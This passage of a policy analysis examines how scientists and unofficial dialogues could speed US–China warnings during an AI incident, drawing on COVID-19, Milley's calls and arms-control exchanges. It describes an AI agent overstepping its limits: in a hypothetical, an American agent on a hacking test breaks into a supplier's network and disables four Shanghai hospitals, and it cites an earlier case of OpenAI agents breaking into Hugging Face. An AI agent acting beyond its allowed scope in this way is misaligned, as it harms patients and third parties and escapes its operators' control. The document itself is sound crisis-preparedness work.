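George Gao headed the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention, and Robert Redfield headed the US CDC. Both were serving officials, so their calls were not track two, though they had come to know each other as virologists. Zhang Yongzhen, of Fudan University in Shanghai, and Edward Holmes, of the University of Sydney, had no official role. The dates below come mainly from the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*, supplemented by the scientists' own accounts.

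| Date | Between scientists | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Gao telephones a British colleague, Jeremy Farrar | Wuhan announces 27 cases of pneumonia |
| 3 January 2020 | Gao and Redfield exchange emails and talk; Zhang receives samples | Police reprimand a Wuhan doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues |
| 5 January | Zhang's team sequences the virus | Wuhan reports 59 cases and no clear evidence of spread between people |
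| 6–10 January | Gao tells Redfield of many more cases | Wuhan publishes no updates |
| 11 January | Holmes posts the genome | Wuhan cuts its total to 41 |
| 20 January | | China confirms that the virus spreads between people |

In the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Interview of Robert Redfield, M.D.* (2022), Redfield recalled hearing of the outbreak on New Year's Eve and then telephoning Gao, but warned that his memory might be imperfect two years later. In 2020 he had told senators that scientists from the two countries were talking by 2 January, according to the South China Morning Post's *US CDC had 'very good interaction' with China after coronavirus outbreak*.

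In the first call, Gao described 27 patients, all linked to one market, and said he saw no evidence that they had infected each other. Two or three days later, Redfield asked about three clusters of relatives among the patients. He doubted that everyone in each family had caught the disease from the same animal. He also noticed that the doctors were counting only people with a link to the market, so they could not have found cases without one. Americans had made the same mistake early in the AIDS epidemic. Gao searched more widely and called back a couple of days later to say there were hundreds of cases with no link to the market.

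If Redfield remembered correctly, his private calls with Gao gave him a far more accurate picture of the outbreak than Wuhan's published figures did. An official notice could not have done this as easily, because Gao learned that the outbreak was larger only after another specialist questioned his method.

How much Gao admitted is less certain. A New York Times reconstruction, republished by Deccan Herald as *25 days that changed the world*, says that on 8 January Gao told Redfield the virus was spreading between people and had infected medical workers, and that Gao became emotional. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with Redfield's account. But Redfield said in his 2022 interview that he had no evidence at that stage that the virus was spreading between people, only his own suspicions. China's official timeline says only that the two men discussed "technological exchanges and cooperation".

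The information moved quickly once it reached the United States. Redfield telephoned the health secretary, Alex Azar, at home on 3 January, and Azar reportedly told his chief of staff to notify the White House's National Security Council. The CDC was soon sending out reports almost every day. This was much faster than Australia's handling of the OpenAI email, largely because Redfield ran the CDC and could contact the government directly.

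Despite his friendship with Gao, Redfield could not get American experts into Wuhan. Redfield said Gao wanted a team to come but asked for a formal letter, because he needed approval from his superiors. In the past, Gao had invited the Americans without one. Redfield offered help by email on 4 January and by letter on 6 January. Azar approached his Chinese counterpart, and Redfield said President Trump eventually asked Xi Jinping. No invitation followed, though one employee each from the CDC and the National Institutes of Health joined a World Health Organization (WHO) mission to China in mid-February.

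Neither Gao nor Redfield raised a public alarm in early January. The United States had also weakened its position in July 2019 by withdrawing the last American doctor stationed inside Gao's agency. Redfield still had some staff in Beijing, but someone in Gao's building might have heard about the family clusters sooner.

### A reassuring call that was wrong

Gao's first call abroad did some harm. Farrar, who then ran the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, describes it in a chapter of his memoir, *If anything happens to me, this is what you need to know* (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023). He had read about the outbreak in an airport lounge and texted Gao, an old friend, who rang back and told him they would not need to worry because the disease was not SARS, the coronavirus disease that had killed nearly 800 people in 2002–03.

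Farrar was relieved, and on 3 January he told senior colleagues that there was "Nothing for Wellcome to do at the moment". The virus turned out to be a close relative of the one that causes SARS. Gao may have believed what he said, since the authorities in Wuhan were telling the public much the same. But Farrar passed on the mistake partly because he trusted Gao. In an AI crisis, an American scientist who sincerely told a Tsinghua colleague that an escaped agent was harmless could similarly delay the hospital's response.

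### How the genome got out

Zhang and Holmes had worked together on animal viruses since 2012. Zhang's team sequenced the new virus on 5 January, about 40 hours after the samples arrived. Holmes recalled in *The discovery, origins and evolution of SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19)* (2021) that the two spoke by telephone that day and that Zhang told China's health ministry what he had found.

China's National Health Commission had reportedly ordered laboratories two days earlier not to publish anything about the disease. Farrar writes that Zhang and Holmes found a loophole, because the ban did not stop them from submitting a paper to the journal Nature, which received it on 7 January. Zhang had also sent the sequence to GenBank, an American public database, but its staff still had to process it.

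On 10 January, a WHO colleague told Farrar that journals were considering papers on the virus. Farrar wrote on Twitter that something was "very wrong" if scientists were holding back critical information, and Holmes contacted him within minutes. Holmes then telephoned Zhang, who was on a plane about to leave Shanghai for Beijing. Zhang told TIME that he asked for "one minute to think" and then agreed to release the sequence. According to Powell's *Sydney Uni's Edward Holmes made the critical move as Covid hit*, Holmes posted the data on an open website 52 minutes after receiving it. It was 9.08 a.m. on 11 January in Shanghai and still the evening of the 10th in Washington.

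Redfield said the CDC developed a diagnostic test within seven to ten days and could not have done so without the published sequence. He credited Gao. Literary Hub's *How Virologists in China Worked to Warn the World About COVID-19* says Gao's team had submitted sequences to another database late on 9 January, while the Congressional Research Service says the team shared them after Zhang and Holmes. The first account may refer to submission and the second to release. Either way, Zhang and Holmes put the sequence on an open website before the Chinese government announced its own.

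Publishing the genome removed two difficulties that a private warning faces. Holmes did not need anyone to pass the warning on, because any laboratory could download the file. Other scientists did not have to rely on Zhang's word, because they could compare the sequence with samples from their own patients. It also helped that Holmes was beyond the reach of the Chinese authorities. But he worked in Australia, so this success is better evidence for scientific friendships with China in general than for US–China ties.

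On 12 January the Shanghai authorities ordered Zhang's laboratory to close for "rectification", without explaining why. The South China Morning Post reported the closure but could not establish whether it was connected with the genome. In April 2024 Zhang staged a sit-in after the authorities locked him out of his laboratory. The Associated Press (2024) called this the latest in a series of setbacks, demotions and ousters since he had published without state approval. Think Global Health instead attributes the lockout to the end of his collaboration agreement with the centre that housed the laboratory. He later regained access, according to Chemistry World's *Chinese scientist who published Sars-CoV-2 genome without approval regains access to lab*.

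Nobody has proved that the first closure was a punishment, but a Chinese AI researcher who knows what happened to Zhang could reasonably worry that sending an unapproved warning would put her job at risk.

### General Milley's calls

When General Milley telephoned General Li Zuocheng on 30 October 2020, the two had already met, an advantage that most officials on the hotlines lacked. Task & Purpose's *Milley defends call to 'very nervous' Chinese officials* (2021) records that they met in Beijing in August 2016. American intelligence that October had suggested that the Chinese military was on alert for an American attack before the presidential election.

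According to a book by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, General Mark Milley reminded Li that "you and I have known each other for now five years" before promising to call him ahead of any attack. A defence official quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Claims that top US general Mark Milley made 'secret' calls* said this version "grossly mischaracterised" the calls.

Other American officials had reassured Beijing that month before Milley did. A former official told Good Morning America that a civilian official, on Defense Secretary Mark Esper's instructions, had already assured China's defence minister that no attack was coming. The two militaries held a video conference on crisis communication in the same week, according to Reuters' *Chinese, U.S. military chiefs hold crisis communication, says China defence ministry* (2020). A Chinese spokesman then told the press that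 the United States did not intend to create a military crisis. Responsible Statecraft (2021) reports that Milley made his call the next day. Because Milley knew Li, his call may still have made the message more convincing.

A military source told the South China Morning Post that the first call had not settled Beijing's concerns. Milley called Li again on 8 January 2021, two days after Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol.

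Freeman and McFarland partly credit track-two participants for the October reassurance, but they may be relying on the same former policymaker whom Founders Pledge quotes. South China Morning Post's *Operation Reset* cites a Chinese government adviser who said that semi-official exchanges stopped for some months in 2020 and later resumed. Both accounts could be true, because some dialogues had moved online, but track two's role in this episode remains uncertain.

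Milley's calls became a scandal when news of the book broke in September 2021. Trump said Milley should be tried for treason if the story was true. The Washington Times (2021) called it highly unlikely that a general would promise to reveal an attack in advance, and reported that senior officials from Trump's administration had expressed surprise and concern. Milley told the Senate that he had cleared the calls through the proper channels. According to Mediaite's *Pentagon Report Says China Feared U.S. Would Start War*, the Pentagon later confirmed that Esper had directed Milley to reassure Li before the election.

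Milley was acting on orders and had direct knowledge of American military plans, but his calls still caused a scandal. A scientist who made a similar call without orders or that knowledge could expect at least as much suspicion.

### Arms control scientists after 1999

In the mid-1990s, scientists at the American nuclear weapons laboratories began exchanges with their Chinese counterparts on verifying arms control agreements and keeping nuclear materials safe. The exchanges ended after a congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report in May 1999 that accused China of stealing American warhead designs and treated scientific contacts as an opening for spies.

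The Cox report was probably not the only cause, since it appeared less than three weeks after the Belgrade bombing, when Beijing had its own reasons to break off contact. The exchanges were also semi-official, because the scientists worked for government laboratories and needed their governments' approval. A more independent dialogue between the US National Academy of Sciences and Chinese arms control specialists lasted longer. It began in 1988, and in 2008 the two sides published a joint glossary of nuclear terms.

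The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has also met regularly since 2019, despite the pandemic, Pelosi's visit and the balloon incident. Most of its members have few technical secrets to give away, so accusations like Cox's would be hard to make against them. But the dialogue has not yet faced a major spy scandal of its own. Recruiting more people from AI companies would make it more useful in an AI crisis, but also more like the laboratory exchanges that ended in 1999. IAPS argues that US–China dialogues between officials last when they meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and benefit both sides. The laboratory exchanges had a narrow subject and obvious benefits, so those conditions may not be enough when one side suspects the other of theft.

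Unofficial contacts that survive a crisis can help governments start talking again. In early November 2023, while high-level contacts between the two militaries were largely suspended, about six retired senior American officers met retired Chinese officers in Beijing. The Wire China (2024) reports that the Pentagon and the White House had asked them to sound out the Chinese side before Biden met Xi the following week. The presidents then agreed to resume military communication. CSIS's *Don't Blink* gives much of the credit to private talks between Biden's national security adviser and China's foreign minister. The agreement came nine months after the balloon incident, so this case offers little evidence about whether unofficial participants could help within hours.

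Freeman and McFarland want Washington to support channels, including unofficial ones, that Beijing is less likely to suspend. Both used to work at the US Institute of Peace, which Congress funded and which took part in such exchanges until the Trump administration shut it down, so they have some stake in the argument. Still, Beijing has cut official military contacts more readily than it has stopped scholars from meeting.

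### Which lessons apply to AI

There are only a few cases, and some successes may still be secret. Milley's calls stayed out of the news for most of a year and became public only because a book reported them. Most of the evidence also comes from the American side.

In an AI crisis, Beijing would probably still be reluctant to take calls from a government it blamed. In the Shanghai hospital example, it would have reason to blame Washington as soon as investigators traced the agent to an American laboratory. But in the earlier crises, the embassy, the fighter and the balloon were already lost when the Americans telephoned, so Beijing gave up little by not answering. If the agent were still moving through the hospital's network, an American engineer might know how to stop it. That would give China a practical reason to answer, as it did in 2020 when it feared an attack was still to come.

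The pandemic also suggests that a voluntary promise to report accidents would probably not be enough. An international treaty requires governments to notify the WHO of a potential international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. Yet the WHO first learned of the Wuhan outbreak from a public website and had to ask China to confirm it, according to the Congressional Research Service. Governments have no comparable legal duty to use the incident channel, and officials embarrassed by an AI accident may wait for permission to report it, as health officials in Wuhan did.

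Scientists would probably find it easier to exchange facts than to get permission for anything. Gao could tell Redfield about cases but could not invite his team. Similarly, a Chinese computer scientist might be able to describe what the agent was doing but could not let American engineers into the hospital's servers.

The release of the genome would be harder to repeat in an AI crisis. A virus's genome is a short file that identifies the cause of the disease, and any well-equipped laboratory can check it against a patient's sample. No single file would explain an AI accident as completely, and publishing the AI agent's methods or the model's weights could spread the danger. Virologists also had public databases and were used to sharing data, whereas AI companies have reasons to keep information secret.

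An AI crisis may also leave less time for such exchanges. Zhang's team had the genome for six days before its release, and Redfield waited two or three days between his early conversations with Gao. The attack on Hugging Face peaked over three days, so an exchange at that pace about a runaway agent might produce its best information after most of the damage was done. That information could still arrive before the two governments had decided whom to blame.

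## What could be prepared in advance, with a worked example

In earlier crises, Beijing refused some American calls for political reasons, and no scientist could have prevented that. Other delays arose because nobody had settled in advance who could speak, whom to call or what to say. Governments and unofficial participants could settle much of this before an AI crisis begins, and most of the work would take few resources.

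### Two plans for the governments

Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) has co-written two plans for official communication about AI incidents. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, he and Clarissa Koh published provisional recommendations for a notification channel.

Elmgren and Koh want a voluntary line used only to share urgent technical facts, not to argue about blame, exchange intelligence or negotiate wider rules for AI. Civilian agencies would run it, because military contacts are especially likely to break down when relations worsen. The State Department and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, would host it in Washington, and the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration would host it in Beijing.

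They also sketch an American "AI Risk Reduction Center", modeled on the office that exchanges nuclear notifications. A State Department official directs that office, and a serving senior military officer is the deputy. The AI center's deputy would instead come from CAISI.

Three tiers would determine when the governments used the channel and how it worked in each case. Elmgren and Koh build on the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them. The distinction matters for staffing, because an office that helps contain live intrusions has to stay open at weekends, unlike one that only exchanges monthly notes on known weaknesses. Staff would also exchange routine messages between emergencies, so that they already knew their counterparts when the first real warning came.

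The plan excludes clearly adversarial incidents that a government has attributed to a state. But one government can make that attribution alone, so Beijing could exclude an accident from the channel by announcing that Washington was behind it. The governments could limit this problem by agreeing to keep the channel open for the first 72 hours, whatever either suspected.

The threshold for an incident also needs refining. Elmgren and Koh's definition requires danger to life or property and an "urgent large-scale response". One hospital with a broken booking system might not qualify, though four probably would.

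In the second plan, published by IAPS, Elmgren and Sarah Godek would make notification one function of a standing body, the US–China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue. Representatives appointed by the two governments would lead a coordinating group, and technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists would sit in subgroups. The governments would introduce the structure in phases. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world.

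This format is adapted from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. The agreement is a better model for learning from accidents than for handling them. After the Hainan collision in April 2001, the two militaries did not hold a special meeting under it until September, in Guam. China cancelled the meetings after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, and they did not resume until 2024.

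The September 2026 agreement broadly resembles the first plan, since both governments have formally announced a dedicated line between their countries. It also created a dialogue that could grow into the body Godek and Elmgren describe. The governments left open the host agencies, the tiers and the definition of an incident, all of which Elmgren and Koh had tried to specify. The resemblance does not show that officials borrowed from IAPS, because a voluntary line is the obvious modest option.

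Military accidents may end up on a separate track, as IAPS recommends. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two governments also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. They would still have to decide who should call if a military AI agent got into a civilian network.

Choosing the hosts may be difficult. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* lists nine American agencies or groups of agencies with something to contribute, but finds that none is clearly responsible for risk-reduction diplomacy with China. It describes a similar problem in Beijing. When an incident begins, officials in each capital could therefore have to work out who is responsible for handling it.

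### What the dialogues could prepare themselves

Participants in the unofficial dialogues could start work on six measures without waiting for the governments. The costs below are rough estimates, and some of the comparable arrangements come from outside AI.

| Measure | Who would do it | Rough cost | Comparable arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact list with deputies | The Safe AI Forum, Brookings and CISS, each for its own participants | A few hours of staff time a month | Computer emergency teams from many countries share contact details through an association called FIRST |
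| Identity checks | Participants, in pairs, at a regular meeting | Less than an hour a year for each pair | Many emergency teams sign their messages with encryption keys |
| One-page incident form in English and Chinese | The Brookings–Tsinghua terminology group, with engineers | A few weeks of drafting and translation | Washington and Moscow began exchanging arms control notifications in set formats in 1988 |
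| Standing permission to brief officials | Employers and governments, at the participants' request | Lawyers' time and some political risk | The Brookings–Tsinghua teams report to their governments after meetings |
| Technical interpreters on call | The organisers, with a donor's money | About $146,000 a year for two people at $200 a day each | The Washington–Moscow hotline has translators on duty |
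| Joint exercises | The organisers, with scenario writers from both countries | Almost nothing for a test call; tens of thousands of dollars for a meeting | The Brookings–Tsinghua scenarios; an official US–China cyber exercise in 2016 |

A contact list has to work at any hour. Office hours in Washington and Beijing do not overlap, so each participant could name two deputies, at least one of them in another time zone. A deputy in London could answer a message sent from Shanghai in the late afternoon, when Californians are asleep. The organisers could send a test message every three months and remove anyone who did not reply.

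The list should include offices as well as people. By November 2026 President Trump had replaced the White House's cyber director after a series of technology outages, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). An American list drawn up that summer would already have named the wrong person for an important post. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan matches questions to Chinese offices. He considers the Cyberspace Administration the best counterpart on mandatory testing of advanced models, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the logical one for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. With a guide like this, an American scientist could ask a Tsinghua colleague whether a particular office had received the message.

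A simple identity check would defeat most impostors. Someone who receives a surprising call could hang up, dial the number on the list, and ask a question that the two counterparts agreed on at their last meeting.

The form would save the most argument if it contained only things that a frightened person could fill in quickly:

1. when the incident began, in both local times
2. which systems it affects, and whether it is still going on
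3. what the AI agent did, without words such as "autonomous" or "attack"
4. technical details that help defenders, such as internet addresses
5. what the sender saw, and what the sender heard from somebody else
6. what help the sender wants
7. who else has the message

The drafters could take categories from existing work. Elmgren and Koh suggest the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents, the public AI Incident Database, and a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology for classifying AI harms. A commentary on Tsinghua CISS's website favours the three groups in the International AI Safety Report, which are misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks. The sender should be able to tick "not known", since accident and misuse may look alike in the first hours.

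The form should not have a box for intent. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to support the online theft of trade secrets "with the intent of" giving their companies an advantage. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable, and points out that neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A scientist filling in the form during a crisis would be even less able to judge it.

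Standing permission is the hardest of the six to obtain. For an American engineer, it could be a letter from her company listing the colleagues and officials she may contact in an emergency and the facts she may give them. A Chinese scientist would need something similar from his university and probably from a government office. Beijing might refuse, or grant it only to a few senior people. Both governments would also find it harder to disown a caller they had authorised beforehand.

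Interpreters need technical knowledge more than diplomatic skill. Even the IDAIS London statement gave different figures in English and Chinese. Bilingual engineers would be less likely to confuse a stolen password with a stolen model. Each side could supply one, so neither would have to rely on the other's translation.

The dialogues already practise discussing accidents, but a drill would test whether a message gets through. The organisers could choose a weekend without telling participants, send a form marked "EXERCISE" in both languages, and time how long it took to reach an official. The results might be embarrassing, but the drill could reveal problems such as a dead telephone number before a real crisis.

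Longer exercises could work through the consequences. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he said. Civilian exercises could start with a 2026 Brookings report on a common understanding of AI risks from non-state actors. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits that report to the unofficial talks.

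### Four hospitals in three days

The following hypothetical case assumes that the incident channel is open, with the hosts that Elmgren and Koh propose, and that the dialogues have taken all six measures.

At 9 a.m. on a Friday in January, the booking and laboratory systems fail at a hospital in Shanghai. By 1 p.m. three more hospitals that use the same software supplier have the same problem and are sending ambulances elsewhere. At 4 p.m. Chinese investigators trace the traffic to rented servers in the United States and suspect an AI agent. It is 3 a.m. in Washington and midnight in California, where the company that built the agent has noticed nothing. The agent is taking a hacking test and has mistaken the supplier's network for part of the test.

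The investigators ask a Tsinghua scientist for help. The table tracks the scientist, his American colleagues, a former US official from one of the dialogues, and the officials who run the incident channel. Times are in hours since the first failure.

| Hour | Shanghai time | Official channel | Former official | Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Friday, 5 p.m. | Chinese officials draft a question and wait for approval | | The Tsinghua scientist sends the form to California; his colleague is asleep, but her deputy in London answers |
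| 9 | 6 p.m. | Still waiting | CISS rings her in Washington at 5 a.m. and gets no answer | The deputy sends the attacking addresses to the security desks of the main American laboratories |
| 12 | 9 p.m. | Still waiting | After one dead number, she reaches a State Department official, who tells CAISI to expect a question | The laboratories search their records |
| 14 | 11 p.m. | The Chinese foreign ministry sends its question | | One company finds a match and shuts the agent down |
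| 18 | Saturday, 3 a.m. | The State Department confirms that the agent came from an American company | She rings CISS, which wakes a senior Chinese official | |
| 31 | 4 p.m. | A patient dies after a long ambulance journey; Beijing stops replying | | The Tsinghua scientist asks whether an intelligence agency was involved; his colleague does not know |
| 36 | 9 p.m. | No reply | She asks CISS what evidence Beijing would want, and passes the answer to the State Department | |
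| 40 | Sunday, 1 a.m. | CAISI sends the company's logs, with hashes that an outside organisation stored before the incident | | |
| 50 | 11 a.m. | Beijing permits a technical call | | Company engineers and the hospitals' defenders talk through interpreters, and find stolen passwords that still work |
| 60 | 9 p.m. | The treasury secretary tells the vice-premier that no American agency ordered the intrusion; they agree to wait for a review | | |
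| 72 | Monday, 9 a.m. | The hospitals' systems are running again | | |

The scientists save the most time on Friday. If the laboratories had waited for the official question, CAISI would have contacted them at about hour 15. With the same four-hour search and an hour to act, the company would have stopped the agent at hour 20 instead of hour 14, and the hospitals would have been fighting it for six more hours.

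They save this time only because of the preparation. Without standing permission, the Tsinghua scientist might have waited until Saturday morning, hour 24, to contact anyone, and by then the official request would already have led the company to stop the agent. Without a deputy in London, nobody would have read his form until about 7 a.m. in California, when the foreign ministry's question was also arriving in Washington. The form also makes it easier to comply with Chinese data rules, because the scientist needs approval only for the few addresses and times he sends, and the hospitals' logs can stay in China.

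The former official does little to stop the agent. She loses two or three hours to sleep and a disconnected number, and her warning helps CAISI act only slightly sooner. She is more useful at 3 a.m. on Saturday in Shanghai, when the duty officer in Beijing has an American confirmation but does not want to wake anyone senior. Her call to CISS gives someone senior a reason to get up. If the duty officer had waited until 8 a.m., China's leaders might have spent another five hours believing that the attack was deliberate.

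The officials on the incident channel are the slowest to find the agent, but only they can say what the American government did. The Chinese foreign ministry spends six hours getting approval for its first question, and Beijing later stays silent for 19 hours while its leaders decide how to respond. In Washington, the State Department cannot honestly offer reassurance until it has checked with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Some of these delays would be shorter if both governments approved a standard first message in advance, because duty officers could send it without asking their superiors.

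The example makes several optimistic assumptions. One company's security staff are awake at 2 a.m., take an email from a stranger in London seriously, and can match an address to a test within four hours. By comparison, OpenAI needed about a week to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The example also assumes that the company recorded the addresses its agent used. Without those records, neither the scientists nor CAISI would have found the source on Friday.

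The scientists would also save less time if a Chinese company's agent had disrupted American hospitals. The company would probably want permission before it admitted anything to a foreigner. American officials might be quick to assume an attack, since Bessent has spoken publicly of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, as Reuters reported.

### Why more contacts add less than they seem

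On that Saturday, Beijing stops replying on the incident channel, but CISS still answers the phone. In a harsher political freeze, CISS might stop answering too, and then every route would fail at once. A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much this matters.

If each of the five links in a route holds with probability 0.8, the whole route works with a probability of about 0.33. A second, independent route raises the chance that at least one works to 1 − (1 − 0.33)², or about 0.55. If there is also a 30% chance of a freeze that closes both routes, that probability falls to 0.7 × 0.55, or about 0.38, cancelling most of the gain from the second route.

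| Routes and assumptions | Chance that a warning gets through |
|---|---|
| One route, no freeze | 0.33 |
| Two independent routes, no freeze | 0.55 |
| Two routes, 30% chance of a freeze | 0.38 |
| Three routes, 30% chance of a freeze | 0.49 |
| Ten routes, 30% chance of a freeze | 0.69 |
| Two routes, 10% chance of a freeze | 0.49 |
| Two routes, 30% chance of a freeze, but the unofficial route survives half of all freezes | 0.43 |
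| Two routes, 30% chance of a freeze, each link at 0.9 instead of 0.8 | 0.58 |

With a 30% chance of a freeze, the chance of getting a message through cannot exceed 70%, however many contacts there are. Ten routes come close to that limit, but an organiser would have to recruit and maintain all ten. Making two existing routes more reliable helps more than adding a third, which is the best argument for test messages, deputies and permission letters.

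Routes also share links in ordinary times. In the hospital case, the scientists and the officials depended on one company's records and ultimately on the same few people in Beijing. If two routes share their first and last links, the chance that at least one works without a freeze is 0.8 × 0.8 × [1 − (1 − 0.8³)²], or about 0.49. The 30% chance of a freeze reduces it to 0.34.

No one knows whether 30% is the right figure. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected new chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington to test the current détente. ChinaTalk describes a call that the Chinese military did not connect, and warns that a hotline might go unused in the same way in a politically sensitive AI incident. The average chance of a freeze is probably too low an estimate here, because a deadly accident at a Chinese hospital could itself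 cause one. Members of the network might answer every test message in a quiet month and still not reply in a crisis.

An organiser with money for one more contact should look for someone who could keep talking during a dispute that silenced the existing participants. Another retired American general would add little to a dialogue that already has three. A scientist in Singapore or a hospital security specialist in London might still get an answer from contacts in Shanghai when Americans could not. Such people would have less access to officials in Washington, so they could not replace the American participants.

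### Duplication, freelancing and leaks

Some of this preparation would be wasted if the official channel that the governments have agreed on opened soon with good staff and clear rules. The dialogues should then give their draft form to the two governments and use whichever version the officials adopted. But neither government has announced that the channel is open, and their talks may take a long time to reach such details. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the "low-hanging fruit" in the short term was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Also, the scientists in the hospital case saved six hours even though the official channel was running throughout.

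Not all of these measures are worth funding immediately. Contact lists, identity checks and a form would mostly use staff time that organisers already pay for. Interpreters on call are much more expensive, and the Packard Foundation's grant for IDAIS in 2025 and 2026 was only $450,000. Before paying a retainer, organisers could run two or three drills to find out whether bilingual participants could interpret instead.

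Freelancing is a more serious worry. A former official who has a contact list and has practised for a crisis may start to think she is supposed to manage it. In the hospital case, she comes close to this when she asks what evidence Beijing would want. The question is useful, but if she also suggested what Washington might offer in return, she would be negotiating without authorisation.

The organisers could reduce the danger with three rules. Callers would tell their own government before they called abroad, or at the same time. They would report only what they knew, and they would never offer or accept terms. Anyone who broke a rule in an exercise would be removed from the list. These rules would not stop a determined person, but people with private numbers will call each other in a crisis anyway, so officials are better off knowing who they are and what they have agreed not to say.

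According to Guest and Williams, participants could leak what their country's systems can do in two main ways. They might reveal it on purpose to build trust, or by accident while discussing something else. A rival could use the information to get around a strength or exploit a weakness. It might also act more boldly once it knew what the systems could do.

A fixed form makes accidental disclosure less likely because it has no space for describing how a model works. Exercises can use invented companies and models. Guest and Williams also point out that governments have sometimes made relations more stable by deliberately revealing capabilities, so secrecy is not always safer. Their analysis covers what people discuss at meetings but not spying on attendees.

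The contact list would interest spies, because it would show whom each country's experts call in an emergency. The organisers should keep it short, store it offline and leave out anything about employers' systems. Even a careful warning would reveal that an American AI agent had escaped and broken into four hospitals, though the Chinese investigators would already know most of that from the hospitals' records.
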